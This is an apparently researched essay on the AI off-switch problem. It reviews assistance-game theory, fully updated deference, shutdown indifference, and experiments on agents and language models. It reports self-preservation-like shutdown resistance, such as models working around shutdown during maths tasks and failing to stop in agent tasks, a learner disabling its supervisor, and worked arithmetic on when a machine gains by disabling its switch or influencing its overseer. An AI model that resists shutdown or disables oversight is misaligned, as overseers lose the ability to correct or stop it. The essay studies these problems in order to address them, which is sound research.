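The off-switch argument assumes that an agent compares the value of acting with the value of waiting. AssistanceZero's policy head doesn't make this comparison when it acts without search. If designers put a switch in the training game, the search could find situations in which waiting is better than acting, and the policy head could learn to wait in them. It would then defer out of habit, and the comparison that justified deferring would have been made during training.

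This kind of habit wouldn't automatically adjust to a more reliable person or a more dangerous action. But it could also be safer than the calculation. A machine following the calculation stops waiting once p passes 0.93, while a network that has learned to wait near a switch might keep waiting as it becomes more confident. We can't say which effect would be larger without an experiment.

Ordinary training would also put little pressure on the network to learn this habit well. Suppose a decision about the switch matters in one game out of every thousand, and a bad decision loses 0.23 points, the difference between waiting and acting at p = 0.7. Always deciding badly would lower the average score by 0.00023 points, while a house is worth more than a hundred. An exact solver would still decide correctly, because it picks the higher-scoring action however small the difference, but a neural network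 could decide badly and still appear to have solved the game. To teach deference, designers would have to make decisions about the switch much more common in training than in normal use.

### What if the machine no longer needs to ask?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more basic objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is unsure of a person's goal has a reason to learn more about it, but letting her decide whether to switch the machine off is only one way to learn. Once the machine has learned all it can by other means, it learns nothing new from her decision and has no further reason to wait for it.

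The machine may disable its off switch even while it is uncertain what the human wants. At p = 0.7, letting her decide is worth 0.63. Suppose the machine could instead disable the switch and study her old messages, at a penalty of 0.02, until it had only a 1% chance of misjudging the action. This is worth 0.70 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.67, so the machine does better by disabling the switch before learning what she wants.

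The objection is most serious when the machine's model is wrong. Its beliefs will then settle on the wrong answer, as with Carey's sign error, and it will resist shutdown in the situation the switch was built for. *Corrigibility*, which Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published in 2015, therefore sets requirements that don't mention uncertainty. In Carey's summary, a machine should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, and none to prevent the press or to press the button itself. Any agents it creates should also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues tried to meet such requirements by adjusting the machine's utility function, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a machine that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

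Russell and his co-authors accept part of the objection. In simulations he ran with Milli and colleagues, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. They regard this as a benefit, and prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of her preferences is at least as good for her as following every order, and better if she sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a driverless car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

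This reply assumes a correct model. Milli and colleagues warn that if the model is wrong, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Yudkowsky and Russell's group therefore seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about whether anyone could know that a model was good enough to make obedience unnecessary.

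Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again with Russell, give a different reason for keeping the switch. Even a machine that knows a person's preferences exactly may not know something she knows, such as that someone is standing behind a door it is about to open, so it could still learn from her decision about whether to switch it off. This is a good reason to defer while people know relevant things that the machine doesn't, but it weakens as machines gain more sensors and faster access to information.

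Russell also said that machines that know exactly what we want are an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his October interview with The Information. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If he is right, some uncertainty about human goals will always remain. But his reported remarks were about the danger of fixed objectives, not off switches, so they are only an indirect answer to Yudkowsky.

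Lasting uncertainty isn't enough to preserve deference. Suppose the machine can never get beyond p = 0.7 for some difficult decision, and the human would judge it wrongly 30% of the time. With c at 0.02, waiting is worth 0.38 and acting is worth 0.40, so the machine acts even though it is still very uncertain. The human can't help it enough to justify the delay. As machines improve, 1 − p will often fall, people will find the machines' decisions harder to judge, and each minute of waiting will delay more useful work. Under the formula, all of these changes make deference less attractive.

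In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues accept that a shutdown instruction needs a special status. If obeying it earns a fixed number of points, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. With a bonus of 100, for instance, a machine would disobey in order to finish a task worth 150. They propose a lexicographic utility, which compares options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can justify disobedience. The machine should prefer shutdown only when someone has asked for it, so that it has no reason to cause the request.

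They show that this meets the requirements in theory, but that a preference that depends on the instruction in this way is hard to learn from data. It would also require changes to a system like AssistanceZero, whose value head produces a single finite number, so that enough reward can always outweigh obedience. A designer could add a separate output for obedience and give it priority. The machine would then leave its switch alone however certain it was about the human's goal, because its designer had ranked shutdown above everything else.

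## What happens when trained agents are tested for deference directly?

Trained agents often defer in tests, but no experiment so far has clearly shown that they do so because they are uncertain about a person's goal. Nobody has published a test of AssistanceZero with an off switch, so the evidence comes from agents trained in other ways. Some deferred because a designer's rule or a user's instruction required it, and others because their reward made deferring worthwhile.

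### Asking a mentor

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained the agent with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. Agents trained this way tend to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor and chose the next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

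The agent asked whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold. Five of the measures used the agent's scores for possible actions. With one of them, the agent asked when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. Two other measures used an anomaly detector to flag unusual game images or unusual activity inside the agent's network.

Across 1,000 test levels, asking for help improved the agent's results with every measure, but no measure did better than asking at random moments. With the measures based on action scores, the agent seldom asked when it came across the coin and asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had made its mistake.

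To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate networks on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. One received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. Another received only the first agent's internal representation of the game, and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. They suggest that the first agent's network didn't represent the coin at all, since running right had been enough to earn the reward.

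The agent was uncertain about its next action, and a rule turned that uncertainty into a request. If it had no representation of the coin, it could not have been unsure whether its goal was the coin or the wall. AssistanceZero has an advantage here because its training forces the network to represent the goal, but the only goals it covers are houses.

In Overman and Bayati's more general Oversight Game, an agent decides whether to act or ask, and a human decides whether to trust or oversee it.

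### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An agent could also leave its off switch alone because it has no preference about how long it runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids. Each game ended after a fixed number of steps unless the agent pressed a button that delayed the end. With an ordinary reward, an agent learns to press the button if it can collect more coins in a longer game.

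The learning algorithm can also affect whether an agent resists shutdown. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues that compared two algorithms. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist it. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best outcome that could follow it, so an interruption doesn't make earlier actions look worse. A2C and AssistanceZero's value head both learn from the rewards that actually followed, so interruptions during training could affect what AssistanceZero learns.

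Thornley and colleagues make the agent play the same grid many times in a row and pay it less for repeating a game length. In round i, a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, removes the advantage of longer games. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long game in round 1. In round 2, its reward is multiplied by 0.95 if it chooses the long game again and by 1.05 if it switches. Since the agent can't tell which round it is in, it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible in the time available.

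Their first agents stored a policy for a single grid in a table. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The results table gives averages over five training runs. Its last column is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length in a given grid and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time.

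| Algorithm and reward | Share of available coins, given the length | Randomness of length |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, indifference | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, indifference | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The indifferent agents even collected a larger share of the coins, perhaps because their random choices kept them from memorising the training grids. But they weren't completely indifferent. Their randomness score was about what an agent would get if it chose one of two lengths 79% of the time.

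Researchers hope this kind of training produces an agent that won't give up points to change its chances of shutdown. Suppose a model expects 2 points if its run ends early and 10 if it ends late, and both are equally likely, so it averages 6. It could make a late end 90% likely by influencing its overseer, but it would lose one point in either case. Its average would rise to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so a model that maximises its expected score would do it. A model that is indifferent to when its run ends would not, because it would score less in both short and long runs.

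*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the study by Cullen and colleagues, describes a test of two language models on 500 choices of this kind. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. Averaged over five training runs, the probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. In the earlier version, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward.

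These are large reductions, but a probability of 0.23 is still far from zero. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score for every length of run, so it had learned a cruder behavior than the theory describes.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an indifferent agent gives up too much reward. If a short game offers a coin worth 2 and a long one a coin worth 4, an indifferent agent averages 3 points, while an ordinary agent gets 4. The table above doesn't show this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They expect an indifferent agent to be useful in realistic settings, where it should act as if it can't affect the chance of shutdown, but they have not tested this.

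Here deference comes entirely from the reward, not from the agent's uncertainty about what people want, so Yudkowsky's objection about a machine with nothing left to learn doesn't apply. But indifference gives the agent no reason to ask questions or to treat a shutdown as a sign that it has misunderstood.

### A learner that could disable its supervisor

Balogh (2026) studied a learner whose own interests competed with people's in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In the simulation, people sometimes ask for water and need it within two steps. The learner earns 3 points for bringing it and a separate reward for working on its own task.

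A supervisor checks what the learner proposes to do. In some versions, the supervisor stops the learner if it proposes something harmful, so the learner earns nothing more. In others, the supervisor corrects the mistake by bringing the water itself, and the learner carries on. Balogh then gave the learner an action that disabled the supervisor. When the reward for its own task was 6, the learner frequently disabled the supervisor in all five training runs of every version with stopping. In the versions with correction, the probability that it did so rounded to 0.00.

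Correction looks much safer on this measure, but Balogh explains that the corrected learners left the supervisor alone because it was doing their work for them, and that they had not learned to help anyone. So an agent can have a low rate of interference simply because it had nothing to gain by interfering.

The learner that risked being stopped had a simple incentive. Let R be the reward for bringing water, r the reward for its own task, p the chance of a new request at each step, and γ the discount factor. Disabling the supervisor pays when

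R/r < γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.82. Since R is 3, the learner earns more by disabling the supervisor once r, the value of its own task, exceeds about 3.7. At r = 2, keeping the supervisor and bringing water on time is worth about 47 points in total, and disabling the supervisor is worth 38. At r = 6, keeping it is worth about 104 points and disabling it is worth 114.

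This learner was not playing an assistance game, because it didn't share the reward of the people it served. It was more like the Minecraft assistants that received points only for their own blocks. Balogh also calculated the learner's updates from an exact model of a very small world. The experiment is good evidence about the incentive, but not about how easily an agent in a richer world would discover that it could disable its supervisor.

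### Language models in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

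Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, who found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once the instructions explained how to let it happen. The models also complied when they learned that the purpose was to replace them with a more capable system, which would be surprising if they had been trying to preserve themselves. It seems more likely that many of the models had treated shutdown as an obstacle to their assigned task.

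Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested this in more ordinary work. They cut short recordings of agents doing tasks, inserted a shutdown request and observed how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

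Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check in a smaller set of 300 tests per model on each of the first two benchmarks. They also planted 32 fake requests per model in files and data that the models read while working. The right response to these was to keep working. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
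|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that ignores an unsigned request isn't necessarily resisting its user, because the message might come from an attacker. Without a signature check, Qwen ignored nearly half of the real requests but never obeyed a fake one, and Gemini did almost the opposite. In the off-switch game, the machine always knows that the human pressed the switch, but a real assistant has to work out who sent a request before treating it as evidence of what its user wants.

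Models sometimes failed to shut down even after verifying who had sent the request. In the sessions with developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. On the command-line tasks the figure was 11%, and in most failures the model hadn't checked the signature at all. When models gave reasons, they often said that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix.

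One of the six messages told the model only that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. It didn't contain an order to stop, yet in the main tests it had the lowest failure rate in all three settings. An assistant that continued only as long as someone wanted the work would behave this way, but the result is weak evidence that the models work like that. Without the signature check, models were most likely to obey an emergency order from a human overseer, so authority may matter as much as the reason. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons don't reveal its underlying motivation.

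### Does theory predict resistance?

Thorstad argues that theory gives us less reason to expect agents to resist shutdown than people often suppose. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

One argument for that claim is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. A catastrophe would also frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. To conclude that an agent would resist shutdown, we need to know its goals and how it weighs them.

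Thornley published another argument in 2024, a theorem that under six conditions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its off switch will try to prevent the press. Thorstad points out that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds in the street but still prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful, so the agent should lower its estimate of what continuing is worth. This reasoning repeats the off-switch argument and has the same weaknesses.

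In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training. Suppose the agent cares enough about future rewards and has learned a goal that favours shutdown in that situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state, one the agent could keep returning to, gives a goal that fits the training equally well but favours avoiding shutdown. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is 9.

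A claim about most goals applies to most agents only if every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because modern networks learn concepts that carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

This seems right for many situations that a language model will meet, but the CoinRun agent learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly and still failed as soon as the coin moved. Whether an agent's respect for shutdown requests carries over to new situations depends on what its network has learned to represent, and neither a count of possible goals nor an analogy can establish that. Thorstad also complained in June that the best evidence of resistance came from a single task. Biyani and colleagues have since tested models on many more tasks. Most models nearly always stopped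 when they could check the signature, but no model did so in every test. None of these tests gave a model the chance to cause a catastrophe.

### Accepting shutdown as a rule

Some developers now want their models to accept shutdown regardless of what the models believe about the user's goal. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules ("Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", THE Journal). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

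An assistant that defers because it is uncertain about the goal may dismiss a person's decision to stop it as a mistake once it becomes confident. If it instead follows a rule to stop when told, it stops even when it is confident, which protects the person if that confidence is misplaced.

However, a rule about shutdown gives the assistant no reason to hesitate before anyone objects. It could delete a user's files without asking and then shut down promptly when she complained. Uncertainty about what she wants would give it a reason to ask first. The two approaches can be combined, so that uncertainty guides the assistant's ordinary decisions and the rule takes priority once someone tells it to stop.

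The rule also has to take priority over the assistant's other objectives, since a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. In Balogh's simulation, a penalty of 1,000 points for neglecting people who needed water failed to prevent the neglect once the learner's own task was worth more than 1,003. No reward can outweigh a veto, because a veto removes the harmful actions from the learner's choices. Networks with a learned veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the veto covered only harm to the people the learner served and did not protect the supervisor, so a learner could have obeyed it perfectly and still disabled its off switch.

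Researchers could test whether an assistant's deference comes from uncertainty or from a learned rule by varying the human's reliability. Counting how often it stops can't distinguish the two. They could add an off switch to the Minecraft game and train the assistant with simulated people who press it by mistake at different rates, giving it some way to recognise who is reliable. If its deference comes from uncertainty, a fairly confident assistant should stop for reliable people but not for unreliable ones. If it has learned a rule, it should stop for both.

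The test would also need situations where the assistant could gain by disabling the switch. Otherwise, it might leave the switch alone for the same reason Balogh's corrected learners did. Researchers could then compare its choices with the probabilities from its goal head to see whether it waits when those probabilities favor waiting.
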